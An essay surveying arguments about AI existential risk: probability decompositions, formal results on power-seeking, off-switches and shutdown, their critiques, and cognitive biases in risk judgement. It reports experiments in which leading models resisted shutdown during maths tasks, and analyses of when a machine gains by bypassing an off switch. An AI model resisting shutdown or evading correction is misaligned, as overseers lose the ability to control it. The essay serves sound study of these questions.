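# Psychological Barriers to Taking AI Alignment Seriously

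## What it means to discount the case for AI alignment

AI alignment is the task of making artificial intelligence systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. This is hard partly because developers do not write most of a modern system's behaviour by hand. Instead, they train the system by choosing a measurable signal of success and running an automatic procedure that adjusts the system until it scores well. For example, a telephone company might train a customer-service program to close as many complaints as it can, and count a complaint as closed once the customer stops replying. Training may then favour long, circular answers that tire customers into giving up, which raises the program's score but leaves customers angrier.

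A cleverer program might work out what the company meant, but the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that a system may understand what people want and still not do it. He compares the problem to the law, where corporations find loopholes all the time.

In a call centre, the harm is small and somebody can switch the program off. The urgent case concerns systems that would outperform people at strategy, persuasion, programming and research, and would act without supervision. If such a system pursued the wrong goal, people might be unable to correct it (some theorems address this point, but they rest on their own assumptions). The worst outcomes are human extinction and a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future, and the risk of either is called existential risk.

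Definitions of existential catastrophe vary. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes permanent stagnation as well as extinction. He also uses "humanity" to mean any intelligent life that originates on Earth, so the end of *Homo sapiens* would not always qualify. Greaves (2023) surveys the rival definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and finds it not completely clear what the term means. Surveys of AI researchers ask more plainly about the extinction or permanent disempowerment of the human species.

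Bengio suggests that people who want to put a number on the danger should estimate four things separately:

- **A:** within ten years, and without new regulation, someone will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a price a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** given A, someone will deliberately instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
- **C:** given A, someone will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
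- **D:** given A and either B or C, existing defences will protect us.

The overall risk is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)), where the term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. With invented values of 50 percent for A, 20 percent for B, 30 percent for C and 90 percent for D, the bracket comes to 0.44 and the risk to 2.2 percent. Someone who accepts the other values but gives the defences a 50 percent chance of holding gets 11 percent. Bengio's catastrophes include some that fall short of extinction, such as severe damage to democracy, and B is misuse, not misalignment, so the existential risk from misaligned AI would be lower than either figure. But the example shows how two careful people can reach very different estimates by disagreeing about one step.

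### Belief, priority and action

Discounting the case for AI alignment means believing in the risk less, giving it lower priority, or doing less about it than the case supports. People who complain that the world ignores AI risk often treat these three as the same, but evidence that someone does one of them can be poor evidence that they do another.

A gap in belief exists when someone's probability is too low. Bostrom's standard for comparison is the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on the evidence now available, but nobody can look that up. Experts' estimates are a limited guide because they vary widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered the question about extinction or disempowerment, and their median answer was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent. At the extremes, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the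 computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent and Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, puts it at effectively zero. A low number is therefore evidence of discounting only if one also has an argument about what the right number is.

A gap in priority exists when someone ranks the risk too low among other problems, whatever probability they give it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured priority and probability separately in a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. For priority, it used the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93 percent of the 89 people who completed both of the study's surveys agreed with the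 statement, while only 57 percent put the risk at 40 percent or more. So at least a third of them held two compatible views, that catastrophe was less likely than not and that mitigating the risk should be a global priority.

This crowd was self-selected, and Soares was the speaker as well as a co-author. Kestin and Soares also report two less committed samples: 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the sentence in July 2023, and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Even the voters' 70 percent is weak evidence of how highly they rank the issue, because respondents can call many things a priority. To measure rank, pollsters have to make people choose between AI and, say, the cost of housing.

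The gap in action is the difference between what people or governments do and what their own beliefs and priorities would justify. The evidence for it consists of budgets, laws, votes and careers, and is easy to misread. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) presents an economic model in which a higher risk of extinction leads people to spend less on preventing it. People in the model can partly or fully hedge against their own deaths by having children, who live on after them, but they cannot hedge against extinction. A higher risk of extinction therefore makes them more impatient, so they invest less in the future, including in preventing extinction. This is a theoretical result, and real people may not behave that way. Still, it means that low spending does not by itself prove disbelief, or even a mistake in reasoning.

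### Why a benchmark is needed

Judging that someone gives AI risk too little weight requires a standard for how much is enough. The usual starting point is to multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. If there is a 1 percent chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million. This is an average over possible outcomes rather than a forecast, since in this example there is a 99 percent chance that nobody dies from this cause. This is why a person can think catastrophe very unlikely and still want a great deal done about it. The calculation doesn't establish whether 1 percent is the right probability. At 5 percent the expected number of deaths is 400 million, and at one in a million it is 8,000.

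Bostrom takes the multiplication much further by counting people who have not been born. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years with a sustainable population of at least a billion, there could be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that a life counts the same whether or not the person already exists. Someone who gives reducing extinction risk a much lower priority because they reject that assumption disagrees with Bostrom about ethics and has made no error about AI.

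Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, avoids this dispute by counting only people now alive. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year. Most of the scenarios Jones models justify spending at least 1 percent. For comparison, Jones's working paper of the same title puts the effective cost of the American response to Covid-19 at about 4 percent of GDP, for a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. The weak point is that nobody knows how much a given sum would reduce the risk from AI. If the spending achieved only a tenth of the hoped-for reduction, it would be worth a tenth as much.

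Bostrom notes that when an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, the chance that the analysis contains a serious flaw may be far larger. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 1 percent, and that if there is a flaw the true risk is one in a thousand. The combined risk is then about eleven in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of error. So anyone who dismisses the danger by citing a tiny probability needs great confidence in the reasoning behind it. An argument for near-certain doom may also contain a flaw, which is a reason to lower very high estimates too.

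### Bias, ignorance and reasonable disagreement

Someone who falls short of the right benchmark is not necessarily biased. In *Bias*, Kelly (2022) defines objectionable bias as a systematic departure from an objective norm or standard of correctness. A bathroom scale is biased if it always reads two kilos light, but merely imprecise if its readings scatter evenly around the true weight. In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, Simon and Read (2023) apply this idea to thinking, defining biased reasoning as a systematic deviation from the way one ought to process information. By their definition, a person can reach the right probability through biased reasoning or the wrong one through sound reasoning.

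Ignorance is different, and a simple test for it, in principle, is to give people the arguments and see whether they change their minds. In the Harvard audience, 60 percent of those who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates after the talk, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. This is consistent with many people giving the risk a low probability because nobody has explained it to them. It is also consistent with newcomers deferring to a confident speaker, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have played a part. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* similarly found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. But people who already worry are more likely to read about safety, so concern may lead to knowledge rather than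 the other way around.

Reasonable disagreement can be hard to tell apart from bias because people start with different priors. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before weighing a new piece of evidence. One researcher might start with a 0.1 percent probability that advanced AI will escape human control, and another with 20 percent. Both then read about an experiment whose result is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. By the rules of probability, the first should move to about 1 percent and the second to about 71 percent. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 70, even though both reasoned correctly.

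It can be reasonable to examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. Psychologists often treat this habit as a sign of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered partly by the conclusion a person wants. *The skeptical import of motivated reasoning* (2023) disputes this inference, arguing that selective scrutiny and even the polarisation of beliefs need not be irrational. For example, if a stranger tells you that your street has vanished, you are right to ask more questions than if he tells you it is still there.

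Kelly adds that whom we regard as biased about a topic depends on what we believe about it. A researcher who puts the risk at 20 percent will consider a colleague who puts it at 0.1 percent complacent, and the colleague will consider the researcher alarmist, but neither accusation is independent evidence about AI.

### A short history of the complaint

The warnings are about as old as the computer. In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage we should expect them "to take control" (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In another passage, also from 1951, he called the prospect a new danger that "can give us anxiety" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

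The statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine better than any human at such tasks could design a still better one. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In a passage reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, which is perhaps the first complaint that the argument was being ignored. Good did not oppose the technology, and *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. In 1970 he argued that even a small chance of its arriving soon deserved attention, proposed an association to study the matter, and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. No such machine had arrived by then, so ignoring him had not yet done any harm.

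By 2014 the complaint was that too little effort was going into the problem. In The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek imagined an alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades, and humanity replying that it would leave the lights on. They could name only four non-profit institutes doing serious research on the problem, all of them small compared with the industry.

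In the preamble to the 2023 statement, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, explained that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern. Signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both Turing Award winners, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The one-sentence statement gives no probability and proposes no policy, which made it easier to sign but also makes it weak evidence of what the signatories would do.

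Warnings about AI had reached a large audience by September 2026. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post with more than 150 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, while a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

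### The explanations on offer

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the arguments people give about AI risk, records each side using psychology to explain the other's views. Some speakers say that people do not grasp the danger viscerally and have become complacent because there has been no past catastrophe. Others attribute the fear to a century of stories about robot takeovers, and one speaker attributes it to the status anxiety of prominent men who are used to being the cleverest person in the room.

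Four positions are worth comparing, and more than one may be true, since people can discount the same risk for different reasons. One is that people misjudge the risk because human minds deal badly with dangers that are vast, abstract and unprecedented. If so, even people who know the arguments and have nothing to gain from rejecting them should discount it. Another is that people who earn their living from AI, or who fear looking foolish, avoid the question or keep their worries to themselves. If so, they should be more concerned in private than in public.

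Sceptics of the danger reply that the doubt is justified, because the argument for catastrophe has weak steps and a fair reader would assign catastrophe a low probability. If they are right, there may be little or no unwarranted doubt to explain, and disinterested people who study the argument closely should often end up unconvinced. The remaining position is that the worried are the biased ones, and that their estimates of the risk owe more to fiction, their social circle, or the appeal of working on the world's most important problem than to the evidence about AI.

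## What the mathematical arguments prove and what they assume

The fear of losing control over AI rests largely on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on. Stuart Russell's example is a robot that fetches coffee. It would have a reason to stay switched on even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes the general argument that some intermediate aims would help an agent across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. LeCun and other sceptics answered that people who fear this are projecting human drives onto machines.

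Several researchers have since replaced the informal argument with theorems. If a proof is correct, nobody can accept its assumptions and reject its conclusion, so the dispute is now mostly about whether the assumptions fit the AI systems that companies train. (Words such as "prefer" and "want" are shorthand in this work for patterns in what an agent chooses, and imply nothing about feelings.)

### Why staying switched on suits most goals

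In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what the best behaviour looks like when nobody knows an agent's goal. In their model, the world is a finite set of states, the agent acts to move between them, and each state has a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

Suppose an agent must choose between an "off" state, which it can never leave, and a corridor that leads to three rooms, any of which it can occupy forever. The agent is perfectly patient, so only the reward of the state where it ends up matters. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties, each end state has a one in four chance of being the best, so avoiding "off" is optimal three times in four. With 99 rooms, it would be optimal 99 times in 100.

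The theorem doesn't need random rewards. The rewards 10, 3, 2 and 1, for example, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. In 6 of them "off" gets the 10, and in the other 18 a room does. Turner and colleagues proved that, whatever the starting rewards, at least as many of these rearrangements favour ending somewhere other than "off" as favour "off". This is what they mean when they say that "most" reward functions favour staying on. They use the video game Pac-Man as an illustration. If the rules of movement stay the same but the rewards are rearranged, it is usually still best not to die at once.

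"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power in a given state as the average, over many possible goals, of the best reward it could obtain from that state. A scaling factor keeps the number finite, and the reward of the starting state is excluded. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in "off" has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Power in this sense means having useful options, which is much weaker than ruling over people.

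Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. They note that most real tasks are only partly observable, learned policies are rarely optimal, and designers choose rewards with some care instead of shuffling them. They conjectured that very patient agents would accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they did not prove it.

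### When a machine will let people switch it off

Turner's agent takes its rewards as given, but *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine that tries to serve a person and is unsure what the person wants. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or press the off switch.

Suppose the machine estimates that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine waits, a rational person who knows the action's true value will allow it when it is worth +10 and stop it when it is worth −20. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so the machine does best to leave the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved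 more generally that, with a rational person in charge, such a machine never gains by disabling the switch, and that it loses by doing so whenever it gives the action some chance of being good and some chance of being bad.

The result can reverse when the machine is certain and the person makes mistakes. If the machine is sure that an action is worth +5, and the person wrongly stops it one time in ten, waiting yields 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on average and acting yields 5, so the machine does better by bypassing the off switch. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the toddler to have an off switch.

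In real cases, the machine is uncertain and the person also makes mistakes. Suppose the person in the original example makes the wrong decision one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 4.6, which is still better than switching off. But if the machine later becomes 95 percent sure that the action is worth +10, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting only 8.45. The person is as reliable as before, but the machine no longer has a reason to defer. This is a problem for relying on uncertainty as a safeguard, because a capable machine should become more certain as it learns.

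Later work relaxed the original assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In that version, a machine can do best by avoiding shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational, and more information can increase or decrease deference.

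The off-switch results are fairly encouraging because they describe a kind of machine that would have a reason to accept correction. But they assume the machine already aims at what the person wants, and giving a trained system that aim is much of what alignment researchers are trying to do.

### Goals that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine given an incomplete aim. A person cares about several features of the world but can tell the machine about only some of them. All the features draw on limited resources, so eventually the machine can increase the features it was told about only by reducing the others.

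Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The overall value is the sum of these four quantities, and their squares can add up to at most 100. This cap represents users' limited attention. The machine's goal includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose the service starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. (These starting amounts are invented.) As the machine moves resources towards its goal, the total rises to 20, when there are 5 units of everything. The machine's own score is still improving, so it continues. If no feature can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start. Someone who checked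 the service halfway through would have concluded that it was working well.

The floor at zero limits the damage here, but the theorem also covers cases without such a floor. Roughly, it applies when pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, and when at least one feature omitted from the goal can fall far enough. Under those conditions, a machine that keeps optimising any fixed, incomplete goal will eventually push overall value below any given level. The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes, and it assumes that nobody changes the goal along the way.

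Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that relaxing these assumptions helps. If the machine leaves the omitted features as they are, every gain on its goal also benefits people. People can also keep revising the goal to list whatever matters most at the moment, which works if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast they react. But the machine must not obstruct the revisions, so this approach still faces the off-switch problem.

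A goal can also go wrong when a system learns it from human choices. People seek some things, such as money, mostly as a means to something else, and a learning procedure may mistake the means for the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even slight confusion of the two can cause severe misalignment. The proof uses one constructed example, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

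### Shutdown buttons and consistent preferences

If nobody can specify a complete goal, one alternative is to give the machine a shutdown button and train it to leave the button alone. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems which suggest that it is hard to create a useful agent that leaves the button alone.

One theorem links an agent's preferences to how it treats its shutdown button. Suppose an agent whose task is to discover facts expects to find 10 if it keeps running and 4 if somebody presses the button. It puts the chance of a press at 50 percent if it does nothing, 10 percent if it tries to prevent a press and 90 percent if it tries to cause one. These options yield 7, 9.4 and 4.6 facts on average, so an agent that wants as many facts as possible will try to prevent a press. If it expected to do better by shutting down, it would try to cause one.

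The theorem also covers agents that don't maximise an average. It assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, ranks options consistently regardless of which others are available, and prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. It also assumes that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the act itself. This last assumption is the most obvious one to challenge, because developers could try to train the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that anyone could confirm that such a dislike was strong and general enough, because developers understand so little about what happens inside trained systems.

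A useful fact-finding agent can't be wholly indifferent to how long it runs, because it has to prefer more facts to fewer. Imagine six short runs, in which it finds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 facts, and six long runs with the same results. If it has no preference between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 3, it must prefer a long run with 4 to the short run with 3. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs.

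The remaining theorem is about patience. An agent that sometimes accepts less now to get more later will, in some cases, also accept a loss now to influence the button later, and a more patient agent will accept a larger loss. This is a practical problem because patience helps make an agent useful.

The results on indifference and patience assume that the agent can rank any two options or regard them as exactly equal. Thornley suggests training agents that lack this property and don't compare runs of different lengths. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid games to choose at random between shorter and longer runs while collecting nearly as many coins as possible within each. Thorstad objects that this makes agents less capable, since they also pass up harmless opportunities to keep working. Still, Cullen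 and colleagues used a theorem as Thornley hoped engineers would, to identify which property to change.

### From idealised agents to trained models

The most common objection to these results is that they describe ideal decision-makers, while companies train neural networks by trial and error. Critics have raised this objection to several steps in the argument that leads from the theorems to a catastrophe.

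In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow isn't trying to become one because the effort and the risk of failure outweigh the benefit. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by stopping to acquire resources. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin adds that arguments like Bostrom's require an account of what it means to promote a goal.

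Gallow then imagines a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires and asks what it would probably do. By Gallow's calculations, it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires as they are, and towards choices that leave more options open later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources, and concludes that the biases support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly. But the calculations oddly assume that how much an agent values one outcome is no guide to how much it values a similar one. An agent that wants paperclips would presumably like most outcomes with many paperclips.

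In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that even an agent that seeks power may not seek much of it. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An argument from the theorems to a catastrophe must show that machines would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues support that step only with their conjecture about resources.

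Thorstad also objects to counting end states. Suppose a designer replaces the single "off" state in the earlier example with nine harmless idle states, and the agent can settle in any of them. There are now twelve possible end states, so by the same reasoning the agent should choose to idle three times in four. If that is right, designers can easily solve the problem by adding idle states. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see the nine idle states as much the same, then counting states was already a poor guide to the agent's behaviour. The three-in-four figure depends on how many meaningfully different options the agent has, which is decided by whoever builds the model.

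Another problem is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. There are many ways to harm her and only one obvious way to help, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. The counting would matter only if training were something like a random draw from the possible goals.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to address this by modelling training directly. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that gives the best behaviour on its training examples, and showed that such an agent would probably avoid shutdown in some new situations. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible. It implies that an agent which has learned not to steal garden snakes is no less likely than before to steal an albino snake, because its training included no albino snakes. Trained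 models generalise from similar cases, though not perfectly.

Thorstad adds that current language models understand human values fairly well. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, GPT-4o said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Bengio points out, a system may understand what people want and still not do it, and a model's account of what it would do is a poor substitute for observing what it does.

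Turner has argued on both sides of the question. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results beyond optimal agents to a wide range of decision procedures. It shows that if changing an agent's goal can redirect it to many different outcomes, and most outcomes require power, then most goals lead to power-seeking. The thesis applies this to trained systems only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". But *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, his essay of the same year, argues that learned policies often don't optimize reward. On that view, reward strengthens whatever habits produced it, and a system can finish training with many such habits without having reward as a goal.

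Even a system that pursues reward need not seek power. A model that seeks high ratings from its grader would probably shut down on request if it predicted that the grader would reward that. The danger is greater where the model could influence the grading, because control over people might then help it get reward.

The most direct evidence on shutdown is mixed. Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three of the most capable models at the time, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. A prompt telling them to comply cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent under the firmest instruction, which said that shutdown took priority over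 everything else. Google DeepMind researchers later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining to them how to shut down.

Thorstad stresses that nothing harmful was at stake and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. That is fair, and a single type of task can't support a general conclusion. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a method for turning any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test, which should help researchers test more types of task. But nobody had given these models a goal of surviving. They seem to have resisted because they had a task to finish, as in Russell's coffee robot example, or because their instructions conflicted, which clearer instructions can mostly fix.

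### From a theorem to a probability

None of the theorems includes a probability of catastrophe. The best-known attempt to supply one is Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first released in 2021. Carlsmith avoids relying on models of agents that maximise a utility function, and instead gives his own probability for each of six premises, assuming in each case that the earlier ones are true:

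- **Feasibility:** by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act on goals (65 percent).
- **Incentives:** there will be strong incentives to build and use them (80 percent).
- **Alignment difficulty:** aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40 percent).
- **Power-seeking:** some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways (65 percent).
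- **Disempowerment:** this will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power (40 percent).
- **Catastrophe:** that loss will be an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5.1 percent. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Small changes to the factors can produce an increase of about that size. For example, raising both 40 percent factors to 56 percent would bring the product to about 10 percent.

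Some critics think that the method produces low numbers. Six premises at 80 percent each give only 26 percent, and people rarely feel confident enough to write 98 or 99. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The error is easiest to make when the steps depend on each other. If two premises each have a 50 percent chance of being true but are true in exactly the same circumstances, the chance that both are true is 50 percent, while multiplying their separate probabilities gives 25. Carlsmith's instruction to assume the earlier premises is the right correction, but following it means imagining a world in which, say, misaligned systems are already seeking power on a large scale, and then estimating how the rest would go. People can easily slip back into judging that last step by today's world. Thorstad's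 restatement of the argument drops the conditions and treats each premise as a separate claim. This is fine for examining the premises one at a time but not for multiplying their probabilities.

The risk estimate can also depend on how the argument is divided into steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides Carlsmith's argument differently and lists as a precondition that some systems know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Making this step explicit shouldn't change the estimate, but someone who gives it 70 percent and forgets to adjust the other probabilities will get a lower one. Leaving out a step that the argument needs can make the estimate too high. One could also list everything that has to go right for humanity to stay in control, multiply those probabilities, and get a small chance of safety.

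The theorems bear mainly on two of Carlsmith's six factors, alignment difficulty and power-seeking, so his numbers can be used to estimate how much the theorems could matter. Someone who found the theorems completely convincing and raised both factors to 100 percent would get a total of about 20 percent, because the other four factors would still apply. Someone who accepted Thorstad's objections and cut power-seeking to 10 percent would get 0.8 percent, and could still agree that every proof is correct.

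The theorems show that a machine could resist shutdown even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, that an off switch is not a sufficient safeguard for every capable agent, and that an incomplete goal that works well at first may do harm later. These results justify treating loss of control as a serious design problem and expecting developers to test for it before they give a system the means to resist them. They don't make an estimate of 20 percent more reasonable than one of 1 percent, so a person who knows the theorems and still gives a low number has not, on that evidence alone, made an error that psychology needs to explain.

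## The view that errors of judgement hide the risk

Many people who worry about AI accept that the formal arguments leave room for doubt, but still think most low estimates of the risk come from ordinary errors of judgement.

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is an early and detailed statement of this view. The chapter collects several decades of experiments on errors of reasoning and suggests how each error might distort judgements about dangers such as engineered viruses and AI. People can't remember a human extinction, because there has never been one. They may treat good news about a technology's benefits as good news about its safety. And because extinction is unpleasant to think about, they may search harder for reasons humanity will survive than for reasons it won't.

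Yudkowsky also reports, as an anecdotal observation, that people who would be horrified by a proposal to destroy Paris will calmly discuss the end of the human species, and that some remark that maybe humanity doesn't deserve to survive. His explanation is that people react to descriptions of events, and that they know the phrase "end of the world" from myths and films.

The most striking numbers in the chapter are about overconfidence. Alpert and Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the answers to factual questions. If people had judged their own knowledge correctly, about 2 percent of the answers would have fallen outside the ranges, but 42.6 percent did. In another experiment, people who put the odds that they were right at a million to one or more were correct only 90 percent of the time. These results strengthen Bostrom's warning about tiny probabilities,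 and are an equally good reason to distrust a casual estimate of 99.9 percent. Yudkowsky admits to the same error. He once gave a 90 percent chance that somebody would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year, and by 2008 he considered this "complete gibberish".

The AI researcher Andrew Critch made a shorter list in 2018 for a draft of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a research agenda known as ARCHES. By then psychologists had failed to reproduce many well-known experiments on bias, so he chose biases that he thought had reproduced well and that obviously mattered for AI. His list is mainly about developers, who might overestimate their control over a system, stick with a failing design because they have invested in it, or come to trust a system just because they see it every day. They might also think their own system is safer than other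 people's, or misjudge the scale of what could go wrong.

Critch left the list out of the published agenda because a prospective co-author asked him to, out of concern that academic AI researchers would know too little cognitive science. That person eventually decided not to be an author, and Critch thought in retrospect that he should have put the list back. He released the passage some time after the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

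Critch was right to ask about replication, but much of his evidence is older than the replication crisis. For the illusion of control, he cites a 1996 analysis that pooled 53 experiments, and for the effect of familiarity, he cites a 1989 analysis of 208 experiments. If researchers tended not to publish experiments that found no effect, the pooled estimates are too large. Both effects may well be real, but none of those experiments concerned advanced AI.

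A bias can explain why people discount AI risk only if it meets three conditions. Psychologists must be able to reproduce it. It must affect judgements about AI as well as about topics such as birds or floods. It must also make people worry too little, because a bias that only makes their worry inaccurate could just as easily make them worry too much.

### Normalcy bias and the 80 percent figure

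Normalcy bias is the tendency to read warnings of disaster as signs that things will go on as usual. For example, someone feels a building shake and doesn't know why. Nearly every alarm they have heard was harmless, so they look for a harmless explanation. They ask the people around them, who know no more than they do, and meanwhile nobody leaves. Disaster researchers use the term "milling" for this kind of checking with others.

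On 11 September 2001, survivors of the attack on the World Trade Center waited six minutes on average before heading downstairs, and some waited half an hour. At least 70 percent spoke to other people first, and about 1,000 shut down their computers. *How to Get Out Alive* (Ripley, 2005), an article in Time magazine, reports these figures from the official investigation by NIST, the American standards agency. It also cites a 2001 study by the sociologist Thomas Drabek, which found that when officials tell people to leave before a hurricane or flood, most check with four or more sources before deciding.

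The best-known statistic about normalcy bias has much weaker support. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, states that about 80 percent of people show symptoms of the bias during disasters and asserts that the same is happening with AI. It quotes io9's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, which gives about 70 percent and lists Time among its sources. Ripley's Time article has no percentage for normalcy bias. She writes that 10 to 15 percent of people stay calm and act effectively, that 15 percent or fewer lose control, and that the vast majority do very little. Subtracting the first two groups leaves at least 70 percent. Other summaries of the research put the inactive group at 65 to 80 percent, so the 80 percent figure may be the top of that range.

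That range doesn't measure disbelief in warnings either. Ripley, quoting the psychologist John Leach, describes the inactive majority as "stunned and bewildered". For *Why people 'freeze' in an emergency* (2004), Leach studied witness testimony, survivor debriefings and official inquiries into shipwrecks and aircraft emergencies. These records can help explain why people freeze, but they don't cover a representative sample of people in disasters. A passenger who freezes in a burning aircraft is also reacting quite differently from a politician who reads a report about AI and puts it aside.

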